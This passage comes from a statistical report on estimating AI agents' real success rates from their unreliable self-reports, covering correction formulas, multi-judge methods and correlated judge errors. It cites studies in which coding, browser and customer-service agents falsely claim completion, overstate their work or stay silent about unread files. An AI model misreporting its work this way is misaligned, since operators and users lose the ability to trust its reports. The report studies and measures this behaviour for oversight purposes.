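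The exact condition uses W(t), the largest total score that a share t of the items could have, which one finds by taking the highest-scoring items first. If m is the average score of all items, a the minimum average for positives and d the maximum for negatives, a share θ is possible when

W(θ) ≥ aθ and W(θ) ≥ m − d(1 − θ).

The positives must have a high enough total score and leave few enough points for the negatives. If no θ meets both conditions, the limits are wrong. This would happen, for instance, if the model began to answer "yes" about half the time on every item. Graded scores can therefore sometimes be used to detect a collapse that would not show up in yes-or-no claims.

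### Reports that are nearly always right

The operator can also assume a minimum or maximum success rate for tasks with a particular report. If at least a share ρ of those tasks succeed, the overall success rate is at least ρ times the share of tasks with that report. In the three-level example, 40% of deployment tasks have a high rating. If at least 85% of those succeed, the overall rate is at least 34%, even if all the other tasks fail. If at least half of the 30% of tasks with a low rating fail, the overall rate is at most 85%.

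This is a weaker version of carrying over the success rate at each score, and the same changes can invalidate it. If the model overlooked three eighths of its failures, as in the earlier example, the operator would report a success rate of at least 34% when the true rate was 20%.

Searching for the report that gives the tightest bound is also risky, because a report may look best because of chance in the labelled sample. Chen and colleagues recommend choosing the candidate reports before looking at the deployment data and using confidence limits that hold for all of them at once.

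### The toxicity example

Chen and colleagues apply their bounds to 1,000 responses, of which experts judged 65% to be toxic. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2, all older models, each labelled every response. GPT-4 flagged 79.5% of the toxic responses and Claude-2 flagged 34.5%. Each of the three models wrongly flagged about 13% to 15% of the harmless responses.

| What the analyst has stored | Limits on the error rates | Range | Width |
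|---|---|---|---|
| Number of toxic votes per response | As measured | 34.8% to 73.1% | 38 points |
| Each model's vote | As measured | 49.7% to 70.7% | 21 points |
| Number of toxic votes per response | With a safety margin | 30.8% to 78.8% | 48 points |
| Each model's vote | With a safety margin | 46.8% to 74.4% | 28 points |

The safety margin allows for sampling error in the measured rates. Storing only the number of votes widens the range considerably, because the count mixes GPT-4's informative votes with Claude-2's poor ones. When each model's vote is stored separately, GPT-4's votes determine both ends of the range, and the other two models' votes don't narrow it.

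All four ranges contain the true 65%, but the team measured the error rates on the same 1,000 responses, so this doesn't test whether the rates carry over to other responses. For a larger set of 28,194 responses, only the vote counts were available. Applying the measured rates to those counts gives a range of 55% to 100%.

### A range of scores that only successes reach

*Mixture proportion estimation* makes no assumption about how the model reports its failures. It takes the distribution of reports among successes in the source data and estimates what share of the deployment reports could come from that distribution. This is useful for agents because their failures may start to look more convincing while their successes look much the same.

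In the three-level model, successes have 10% low, 30% medium and 60% high ratings, and the deployment shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. Each row below would produce exactly those shares:

| Success rate | Failures rated low | Failures rated medium | Failures rated high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66.7% | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 20% | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| 0% | 30% | 30% | 40% |

A success rate above 66.7% is impossible, because the successes alone would produce more than 40% high ratings. Every lower rate is consistent with the data. In general, the largest possible success rate is the smallest value of p(r)/f1(r) over all reports r, and the data give no lower limit without a further assumption.

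The usual further assumption is *irreducibility*, meaning that the distribution of failures is not a mixture that contains the distribution of successes. The second row violates it, because a third of the failures have ratings distributed exactly like the successes, and the other two thirds have 70% low, 30% medium and no high ratings. Only the first row satisfies it, so under this assumption the success rate is 66.7%.

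In that row, only successes receive a high rating, which makes the high ratings an anchor. High ratings go to 60% of successes and 40% of all tasks, so the success rate is 0.40/0.60. The operator can calculate this without knowing anything else about the failures.

If failures reach the high ratings too, the estimate is too high. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility*, give the size of the error as

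(1 − θ)β,

where β is the largest share of failures that one could treat as having the successes' distribution. In the second row of the table, β is 1/3 and the error is 17 points. In the third row, β is 7/12 and the error is 47 points. So without irreducibility, the method still gives a valid upper limit on the success rate, provided that successes receive the same reports as before.

Yao and colleagues note that irreducibility is hard to check because nobody has a sample of the unknown component. They propose moving a small part of that component into the known one to create an artificial anchor. In their example, the true share is 0.5, and standard methods return 0.7 while theirs returns about 0.5. But the operator would have the same data in every row of the table above, so any method would give the same answer for all four rows, and that answer can be correct for at most one of them.

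Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues show in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) that irreducibility requires the chance of a positive outcome to reach 100%, or come arbitrarily close to it, for some inputs. They describe several applications where this assumption fails. One is estimating how many people in a target group will buy a product, given data on past buyers, because no set of recorded characteristics makes a purchase certain. The coding agents tested by Kaddour and colleagues had overlapping scores and were also far from meeting this requirement.

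An imperfect anchor can still be useful if the operator knows how imperfect it is. Zhu and colleagues prove that the share can be identified if the highest chance of a positive outcome within some region is known. In the three-level example, if 75% of highly rated tasks succeed, the success rate is 0.75 × 66.7% = 50%. If the operator knows only that at most 90% of them succeed, the upper limit drops from 66.7% to 60%. The 75% or 90% figure has to come from somewhere other than the unchecked reports.

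### Several judges and no labels

Having several judges assess each task also provides more information. The judges could be the model itself, a second model and an automated reviewer. With three judges, a task can receive eight patterns of yes and no answers. The shares of these patterns must add up to 100%, so they provide seven independent equations. There are also seven unknowns, which are the success rate and two error rates for each judge.

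| Design | Equations | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 3 |
| Two judges | 3 | 5 |
| Three judges | 7 | 7 |
| Two judges, two groups of tasks | 6 | 6 |

*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the same count for three diagnostic tests. The best-known method of this kind is from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). Dawid and Skene wanted to estimate the error rates of people compiling patient records when the true answers were unavailable. Like Saerens and colleagues' method, theirs alternates between estimating the hidden answers and updating the rates.

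The count works only if the judges' errors are independent, given whether the task succeeded. Without that assumption, each of the eight patterns could have any frequency among successes and any frequency among failures, so three judges would leave fifteen unknowns.

Two judges are enough if there are two groups of tasks with different success rates, as Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed. Each judge must have the same error rates in both groups. Suppose two judges review the work an agent did for two customers:

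| | Customer A | Customer B |
|---|---|---|
| First judge approves | 76% | 48% |
| Second judge approves | 76% | 48% |
| Both approve | 65.6% | 34.8% |

1. If the two judges' verdicts were unrelated, both would approve 0.76 × 0.76 = 57.8% of customer A's tasks. The excess is 7.84 points for customer A and, by the same calculation, 11.76 points for customer B.
2. With independent errors, this excess arises only because both judges respond to whether the task succeeded. It equals g²θ(1 − θ), where g is the gap between a judge's approval rates for successes and for failures.
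3. The approval rate differs by 28 points between the customers, which equals g(θA − θB).
4. Dividing the excess by the square of that difference removes g. This leaves θA(1 − θA) = (θA − θB)² and θB(1 − θB) = 1.5(θA − θB)².

The solution is a success rate of 80% for customer A and 40% for customer B. Each judge approves 90% of successes and 20% of failures, a gap of 0.28/0.40 = 70 points. A mirror-image solution also fits, with success rates of 20% and 60% and judges who approve failures more often than successes. To rule it out, the operator must assume that the judges are better than chance.

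Hui and Walter tried this on two tuberculosis tests, given to 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second were infected, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of infections. These miss rates were close to the 3.0% and 3.3% found in a separate study of 362 patients with infections confirmed by culture.

They considered independence reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. It is less obviously reasonable for the two skin tests in their own example. The method assumes that judges agree beyond chance only because they respond to the truth, so shared mistakes make them look more accurate than they are. If the two judges in the customer example both approved 12% of failures instead of 4%, and 85% of successes instead of 81%, the estimated success rates would be 78% and 45%.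 The judges would seem to approve 95% of successes and 9% of failures, although each still approved 90% of successes and 20% of failures.

Hanada and Futami use these methods to repair a model's confidence scores. With two reviewers, they form the two groups from the model's own high and low scores. With three, they need no groups. After estimating the reviewers' error rates, they correct the verdicts at each score level, much as the Rogan-Gladen correction does. On four tabular datasets with simulated reviewers, the best version reduced the average calibration error from 6–11 points to 1–2 points. Recalibrating to the uncorrected verdicts usually increased the error.

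The simulated reviewers had independent errors by design. Hanada and Futami also tested their method on images with labels from three people, whose errors were not guaranteed to be independent. The corrected method still improved calibration against the reference labels, while fitting the scores to the people's average answer worsened it. But the task was only to tell animals from vehicles, and people probably make fewer of the same mistakes there than reviewers of an agent's code would. The method also assumes that a reviewer's error rates don't depend on the model's score, which is false if confident-looking mistakes are harder to spot.

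### How independent are language-model judges?

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures how much language models' errors overlap. Nine models, which came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The main test used 1,000 sentence pairs, each labeled by 100 people, and treated the majority label as correct.

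Kohli recorded which pairs each model got wrong and calculated the correlation between every two models' errors. The average was 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × average correlation] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only about 2.6 effective votes.

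The nine-model panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation with the same error rates but independent errors. The best single model reached 71.8%, so adding the other eight raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Using models from different developers helped little. Errors had a correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. In a different task, choosing the better of two responses, the nine models provided 1.99 effective votes.

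Some of this correlation could come from ambiguous sentences that people also disagree on. But on the pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, there were still only 2.67 effective votes. When Kohli looked at each true label separately, which is closest to what Dawid and Skene's method assumes, the number ranged from 1.85 to 2.40. These models are no longer the newest, and judging sentences differs from judging an agent's work, but an operator would need good evidence before assuming that other models' errors are independent.

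Dawid and Skene's method did not solve the problem. It chose the right label for 70.7% of the pairs, slightly fewer than a simple majority vote. On another dataset it improved accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%. Kohli did not report how well the method estimated the share of each label, which an operator would want for a success rate.

Newer methods often keep Dawid and Skene's assumption that judges' ratings are independent given the quality of the item. One such method, *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026), combines ratings from several language models by estimating how reliable each one is. It needs fewer items than Dawid and Skene's method.

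### What agreement cannot show

A model that assumes judges make independent errors can fit their verdicts perfectly and still measure something other than success. Suppose three judges respond only to whether a patch looks right, and 75% of patches do. Each judge independently approves 95% of those and 5% of the rest. A success rate of 75% and error rates of 5% then satisfy all seven equations. But if only two thirds of the patches that look right work, and none of the others do, the true success rate is 50%, and each judge approves half of the failures rather than the estimated 5%. Adding more judges of this kind would make the 75% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 50%.

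Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, prove a general version. They assume that the agents' outputs depend on the truth only through some shared representation, such as "looks right". The distribution of the outputs is then the same however that representation relates to the truth. If the final decision depends only on the representation, its accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%, and no statistic of the outputs can narrow that range.

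They also prove that adding agents can't reduce the error rate below a certain floor. In the patch example, a third of the patches that look right don't work, so any decision based on the judges' verdicts is wrong on at least 25% of all patches.

Chang and Zhang illustrate the problem with a hypothetical conference where three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers. Human experts would accept 120 of the nominated papers, or 60%. The nominations fit an acceptance rate of 0% or 100% just as well, unless the reviewers err independently of one another both on acceptable papers and on unacceptable ones. Methods such as Dawid and Skene's can estimate error rates relative to a hidden class, but treating that class as the truth is an assumption that can't be tested from the outputs.

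### Calibrating a model against its own answers

The most extreme case of related judges is a single model that answers the same question twice. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, use such repeated answers to calibrate confidence scores without any labels:

1. Generate two answers to each question in an unlabelled set, and record whether they agree.
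2. Give the first answer a score, either from the probabilities the model assigned to its words or from a small predictor trained on the agreement of other answers.
3. Find the share of agreements at each score, using a curve that never falls as the score rises.
4. In deployment, generate a single answer and report the value of the curve at its score as the confidence.

One comparison per question is very noisy, but the noise averages out over many questions with similar scores. The result estimates how often the model would repeat its answer, which may differ from how often the answer is right. If a model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, the method treats that answer as certain. The method can also underestimate accuracy. If the model answers every question correctly 80% of the time and its wrong answers never match, two answers agree only 64% of the time.

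Zollo and colleagues tested nine small open models on mathematics and six of them on general questions. The table shows the average calibration error in percentage points, first with unlabelled questions from the same dataset as the test questions, then with unlabelled questions from a different dataset.

| Source of the confidence score | Maths, same dataset | Maths, other dataset | General questions, same dataset | General questions, other dataset |
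|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities, uncorrected | 10.2 | 10.1 | 29.3 | 29.0 |
| The model's stated confidence | 13.5 | 13.5 | 40.1 | 39.8 |
| Word probabilities, corrected by agreement | 4.5 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 18.0 |
| Trained predictor, corrected by agreement | 4.6 | 9.5 | 11.9 | 15.7 |

With matching questions, the method removed more than half of the error. Calibration with true labels did only slightly better on maths (3.8 points) but clearly better on general questions (6.4 points). The ranking of right and wrong answers improved less. The trained predictor raised the AUROC from 65.5% to 68.5%, compared with 73.2% when trained on true labels.

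Much of the benefit disappeared when the questions came from another dataset. On maths, correcting the word probabilities made them worse, and the trained predictor was barely better than no correction. More of the benefit remained when the language changed. The trained predictor's error was then 7.6 points, compared with 13.5 for uncorrected word probabilities.

An operator can avoid this kind of shift by collecting the pairs of answers on deployment questions, since the method needs no labels. The operator must still assume that agreement tracks correctness there as well as it did in the tests. The method also requires a way to tell whether two answers match, which is easy for numbers but much harder for two different patches to the same bug.

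## How AI agents' success reports change across models and settings

Agents that never disagree can still all be wrong, so most operators will rely on error rates measured in earlier tests. Studies from 2025 and 2026 measured those rates for many AI agents, or published the counts needed to calculate them. The rates differ greatly between models and kinds of task, and sometimes a new prompt alone changes them.

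### How far agents overstate their success

The largest gap mentioned so far, between an average estimate of 77% and a success rate of 22%, comes from an experiment on 100 tasks that Kaddour and colleagues drew at random from SWE-bench Pro. This benchmark consists of difficult software changes that average 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks. The second agent, which estimated the chance of success, could read the code but not run the tests.

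Agents were more likely to be overconfident when they failed than underconfident when they succeeded. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates before starting work averaged 99%.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested a wider range of models on easier tasks. They asked Llama, GPT and Claude models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They switched off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve a task before predicting whether it would succeed. The prompt warned that a failure after a confident prediction would have serious consequences, but every model still overestimated its success rate. Among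 the Claude models, the overestimate shrank steadily as general ability rose, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. An operator therefore can't assume that an upgrade will reduce the overestimate, or know by how much.

### The same model, asked differently

In some of these experiments, a model's reports changed while its success rate stayed the same. Kaddour and colleagues had the second agent review each finished patch twice, once with a standard prompt and once with instructions to look for bugs first. With the second prompt, GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates were 11 points lower for working patches and 12 points lower for failing ones. An operator who tested with the first prompt and deployed with the second would see average confidence drop by about 12 points and could easily mistake this for a fall in the success rate.

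For the other two models, scores fell more on failing patches than on passing ones (18 points against 5 for Gemini 3 Pro, 16 against 8 for Claude Opus 4.5). The bug-hunting prompt may therefore have made their scores more informative as well as lower, although with 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance.

Experience can also change a model's reports. In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, with a one-dollar reward for each success and a one-dollar penalty for each failure. They chose the tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to do each one. After several contracts, with the earlier results still in view, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had lowered its average estimate somewhat and turned down about half the contracts. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates. All the models still predicted success more than half the time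 on the ninth contract. The true success rate was constant by design, so a correction that attributed Claude's lower estimates to harder tasks would have been wrong. The same error could occur with an agent that remembers its past results in deployment but started every test with an empty memory.

The two teams also found opposite trends during a task. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for an estimate after every tool call on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which is easier than SWE-bench Pro, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. When Kaddour and colleagues had a second agent judge partly finished work, Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. The models and tasks differed, so the results aren't directly comparable. But Barkan's team asked the working agent about its own progress, while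 Kaddour's team asked an observer to look for signs of confusion, which may well explain part of the difference.

### From one kind of task to another

Advani provides the clearest evidence on how false-claim rates vary with the setting. Advani used 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents change bookings, process returns or fix phone problems, and a program checks the database afterwards. The conversations cover eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Advani sorted the closing messages of failed conversations by their wording into false claims of success, honest admissions and ambiguous endings. These labels matched a human reader's in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

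False claims of success made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks. Advani did not use these rates to correct anything. The calculation below, which is not in the paper, applies the Rogan-Gladen correction to the paper's counts. It treats every successful conversation as a success claim, because Advani classified only the endings of failed conversations, and it treats ambiguous endings as no claim.

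| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,797 | 4,029 | 4,050 |
| Share with a success claim | 88% | 88% | 89% |
| True success rate | 78% | 78% | 89% |
| Corrected with the airline false-claim rate | 78% | 79% | 81% |
| Corrected with the retail false-claim rate | 77% | 78% | 80% |
| Corrected with the telecom false-claim rate | 88% | 88% | 89% |

A developer who had tested the agents on telecom tasks and deployed them at an airline would estimate a success rate of 88% when the true rate was 78%. The correction would have removed almost none of the overstatement. Applying the airline rate to telecom lowers a nearly accurate raw figure of 89% to 81%, so the developer would have done better not to correct it. Counting ambiguous endings as claims increases both errors slightly, to 11 and 12 points.

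The reports would not reveal the problem, because the share of claims is almost the same in all three columns and every corrected rate looks plausible. But the correction works well between airline and retail, with errors of about one point.

It is unclear why telecom is so different. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also act and check whether the phone works, and Advani suggests that this discourages false claims. But telecom is the only domain of this kind, and it produced just 15 false claims. The rates also pool eight models, so some of the difference could come from which models failed in each domain.

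Rates can also vary within a single benchmark. Advani looked at failed runs on AppWorld's everyday app tasks in which the agent had written either "success" or "fail". The share marked "success" was 94.5% for tasks in the music app Spotify and 65.2% for tasks involving Amazon. It was also higher on the easiest tasks (88%) than on the hardest (70%), the opposite of what one might expect if failures were simply harder to notice on hard tasks. The agents used models from GPT-4o's generation or earlier, so these percentages are probably out of date.

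### From one model to another

In the customer-service data, the false-claim rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. If an agent claimed success in 88% of conversations, its corrected success rate would be 86% at the lower false-claim rate and 43% at the higher one. Training a model to reason at length doesn't necessarily help. Advani found that the Qwen model's written reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

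In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran two very different agents on the same 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. One was a system of three cooperating roles built on qwen3.7-plus, and the other was UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model. The paper gives the number of claims and false claims, from which the two error rates can be calculated.

| | qwen3.7-plus system | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
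|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 290 (80%) | 113 (31%) |
| Completion claims | 331 | 214 |
| False completion claims | 64 | 118 |
| True-claim rate | 92% (267 of 290) | 85% (96 of 113) |
| False-claim rate | 90% (64 of 71) | 48% (118 of 248) |

The stronger agent fails much less often, but when it fails it almost always claims to have finished. Of its 64 false claims, 61 mentioned no obstacle. If an operator corrected its claims with the weaker agent's error rates, the estimated success rate would be 118%. Correcting the weaker agent's claims with the stronger agent's error rates would give about −1,600%. Both estimates are impossible, unlike those for airlines and telecom, so the operator would know that something was wrong.

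The stronger agent's own error rates hardly help either. The gap between its true-claim and false-claim rates is 2 points, with a standard error of about 4, so its claims may carry no information. This gap slightly understates how informative the claims are, because most of the 23 solved tasks without a claim are probably impossible tasks that the agent correctly refused to start. Without the 20 refusals, the gap would be about 9 points, which is still too small for a useful correction.

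Kumar and colleagues conclude that greater ability made the agent better at the work and less inclined to report trouble, since the weaker agent declared failure 142 times and the stronger one never did. But many of those 142 declared failures may just be runs that ran out of steps, because 147 of the weaker agent's runs ended without a completion claim and 147 hit the 100-step limit. Two agents are also too few to establish a trend.

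On tests of factual knowledge, the leading models still differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer when they don't know the right one. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, asks them difficult questions and lets them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of all those it fails to answer correctly. If we treat an answer as a success claim, this is the false-claim rate. In late 2026 the lowest rate was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. The firm reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). A model that answers 80% of the questions would get 79% of all the questions right if its false-claim rate were 4%, but only 51% if the rate were 59%.

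The effort setting alone can change a model's rate. In October 2026, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gave rates for Gemini 4 Carbon of 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort. These rates are for answering questions, which is much simpler than completing a task with tools, so they don't carry over to agents. But they give no reason to expect differences between agents to disappear as models improve.

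### Agents that nearly always report completion

Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, tested AI agents on 519 tasks on copies of seven websites. They ran each task once normally and once with a change that a competent person could work around, such as a slow server, a decoy email or a "Saved" message for something the site had not saved. The instructions and the test of success stayed the same. The table covers the six agents that read the page as text.

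| Agent | Success, normal site | Success, changed site | Changed-site runs ended by declaring completion | Share of those that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 45% | 99–100% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 43% | 99–100% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 35% | 99–100% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 33% | 15% | 99–100% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | 32% | about 65% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 28% | about 65% | 58% |

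No correction based on the completion signal can work for the first four agents, because they declare completion on virtually every run, whether it succeeds or fails. The numerator and denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula are then both close to zero. On the changed sites, GPT-5.4-mini succeeds a third as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro but declares completion about as often.

Reusing the old success rate for runs the agent declares complete would also fail. If Gemini 3.1 Pro also declares completion on nearly every normal run, its declared completions are correct 72% of the time on the normal sites and 46% of the time on the changed ones.

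The last column, which Yin and colleagues call the "false-positive rate", is the share of completion signals that are wrong. The correction requires a different number, the share of failed runs that end with a completion signal. For GPT-5.4-mini, 85% of completion signals are wrong, and nearly 100% of failed runs end with one. For the two Claude agents, the published counts imply that about 52% of failed runs and well over 90% of successful runs end with the signal. That gap would be large enough for a correction if it stayed the same.

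An agent can end a run and explain in the same message that it could not do the job, so a completion signal isn't quite a success claim. The text of the final message may therefore be more informative than the signal. Yin and colleagues searched the agents' final reasoning for words such as "saved" or "submitted" and found them in many of the failed runs, but a keyword search can't show how often an agent claimed success.

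In one especially harmful kind of change, the website showed a success message without carrying out the action. The six agents had 504 runs with this change, and 70% of them failed. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return on a shopping site, received the false confirmation and finished without checking the order. People coped better with the changes overall. Their first-attempt success rate fell by 10 percentage points, from 76% to 66%, on 140 of the tasks, while the six agents' success rates fell by 18 to 28 points on the full set.

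The two AppWorld designs that write "success" whenever they finish leave the status field empty when they stop midway. This happened in 36% of runs for one design and 53% for the other. An empty field probably indicates failure, and an operator could use it to estimate how many runs stopped midway, but the field doesn't show which of the finished runs worked.

### What counts as a success claim

An operator has to decide which of an agent's final reports count as success claims, even when the reports vary from run to run, and this decision can greatly change the false-claim rate. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted within what the model could read at once. The researchers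 used the record of each run to determine which files the agent had opened, and they counted a file as read if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it.

By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the final report explicitly claimed full coverage, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The next table shows five of the models.

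| Model | Incomplete reviews with an explicit false claim | Incomplete reviews with a false claim or no disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 74% | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 10% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 34% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 56% | 96% |

Grok-4.6 looks far more reliable than Claude Fable 5 if only explicit statements count as claims, but the two are practically the same if silence counts too. An operator who uses published error rates has to apply the same definition of a claim to the deployment reports. A customer who reads a review without caveats will probably assume the review was complete.

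The rates also depend on how the work is organised. In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents (helper agents that do part of the job). With subagents, the three Claude models completed more reviews, but a larger share of their incomplete reviews were misleading. The added instruction changed both the success rate and the false-claim rate, which label shift rules out. For the three GPT models, coverage also rose, but nearly all incomplete reviews were misleading with or without subagents.

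Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the scenarios mainly on Claude Opus. The percentages are therefore not estimates for agent work in general.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and compared them with records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%), and three or more in 57.

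This 37% is a share of all reports, including those on successful work, and one wrong detail is enough for a report to count, so it isn't a false-claim rate either. One agent created the right files but miscounted the items on a to-do list. Another merged the changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the work to the wrong repository. Only the second error means the task failed. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents retracted or corrected after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. That set excludes false claims that no user noticed, so the proportion may differ among unchallenged claims.

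### Conditions that favour a correction

The airline and retail results suggest that error rates can carry over between similar jobs when the same models do them. The prompt, the effort setting, any memory of past results and the use of subagents also have to stay the same, since changing any of these altered the reports in at least one experiment. Under matching conditions, even poor scores can be easy to recalibrate. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates and reduced the average calibration error from 42 points to 1, but the corrected scores ranked the patches as poorly as before.

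How similar the tasks must be is harder to say. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) asked older models to predict missing columns in 31 datasets on subjects such as medicine and finance. For GPT-4o-mini, only 19% of the variation in performance was between datasets. The other 81% was between columns of the same dataset, so good results on one medical question were weak evidence of good results on another. Much of the variation between columns arose because some were harder for any method to predict. When Ren and colleagues measured performance relative to a conventional model trained on labelled data, the share between datasets rose to 53%. The model's rating of its own skill at a task was a comparatively unreliable guide to its performance.

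These results concern the quality of predictions rather than false-claim rates, but they suggest that a subject area should not be treated as a task family. Task length may be a better way to group tasks. In the OSWorld runs, the qwen3.7-plus system's completion claims were right 88% of the time within ten steps and 41% of the time after more than fifty.

Source labels also become outdated quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced its knowledge test in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus came first overall, mainly because it rarely guessed. A year later, another Claude model, Fable 5.2, had the highest accuracy, at 79%, but Gemini models had the lowest guessing rates. A rule of thumb about which developer's models are cautious would have become outdated in less than a year. Advani found a similar decline for a simple text classifier that flags false success claims. Trained on conversations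 with 2024 models, it reached an AUROC of only 73% on conversations with newer models, compared with 83–85% when trained on the newer conversations.

The exact false-claim rate matters less when the agent's work is independently checked as it happens. In the telecom tasks, where the customer could see whether the phone worked, any false-claim rate between 0% and 10% gives a corrected success rate between 88% and 89%. In the airline tasks, a false-claim rate between 30% and 60% gives a corrected success rate anywhere from 70% to 83%. If an operator can arrange for customers or automatic tests to expose failures, agents may make fewer false claims, and an error in the assumed false-claim rate changes the corrected success rate less.

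A second model that reads the transcript may not be an independent check. Advani asked five models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, to judge whether the customer-service agents had completed their tasks. The best combination of judge and prompt had an AUROC of 64% for telling false successes from real ones, and giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. The judges tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done.

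Newer models do better at catching unfaithful claims when they can compare each statement with the work records. Yang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra do this with a detailed checklist based on the errors they had found. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 60%.

Signs of trouble in an agent's behaviour can also replace its claims. Kumar and colleagues built a monitor that tracks features such as repeated changes of approach, unusual screen changes and the amount of text the agent produces. At one setting, it raised an alarm on 42% of the qwen3.7-plus system's failures and 7% of its successes. The gap was 36 points, compared with 2 points for the system's own claims, so an operator could put the share of runs without an alarm into the Rogan-Gladen formula. But the monitor's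 error rates also have to stay the same, and its false alarm rate tripled when Kumar and colleagues replaced the planning model with Claude Opus 5.

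## What a small fresh labelled sample adds

Every correction so far tries to avoid checking deployment tasks. Suppose the operator in the claims example instead picks 225 of the 10,000 tasks at random, checks them by hand and finds that 135 succeeded. The estimated success rate is 60%, with a 95% margin of ±6.4 points. This begins to separate the two competing answers, 60% if the old claim rates still hold and 72.8% if claims still mean what they used to. When the true rate is 60%, a sample of this size rules out 72.8% about 97 times in 100.

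Detecting smaller differences takes more labels. In the version with short and long tasks, the true rate was 55%, and both answers, 72.8% and 60%, were wrong. A sample of 225 labels would usually rule out the first but not the second. A margin of ±5 points takes about 380 labels, and ±2.5 points takes about 1,500, because halving the margin requires four times as many.

The 225 outcomes establish very little by themselves. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives the range that remains if the unchecked tasks could have turned out in any way, which here is 1.4% to 99.1%. The much narrower margin comes from choosing the tasks at random, so the checked tasks are unlikely to differ much from the rest.

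### Sampling error against a wrong assumption

When the false-claim rate rose from 40% to 60%, the Rogan-Gladen estimate was 23 points too high, and a million more reports would not reduce that error. With 225 fresh labels, the operator could estimate the true success rate of 37% to within about 6.3 points, without knowing the false-claim rate.

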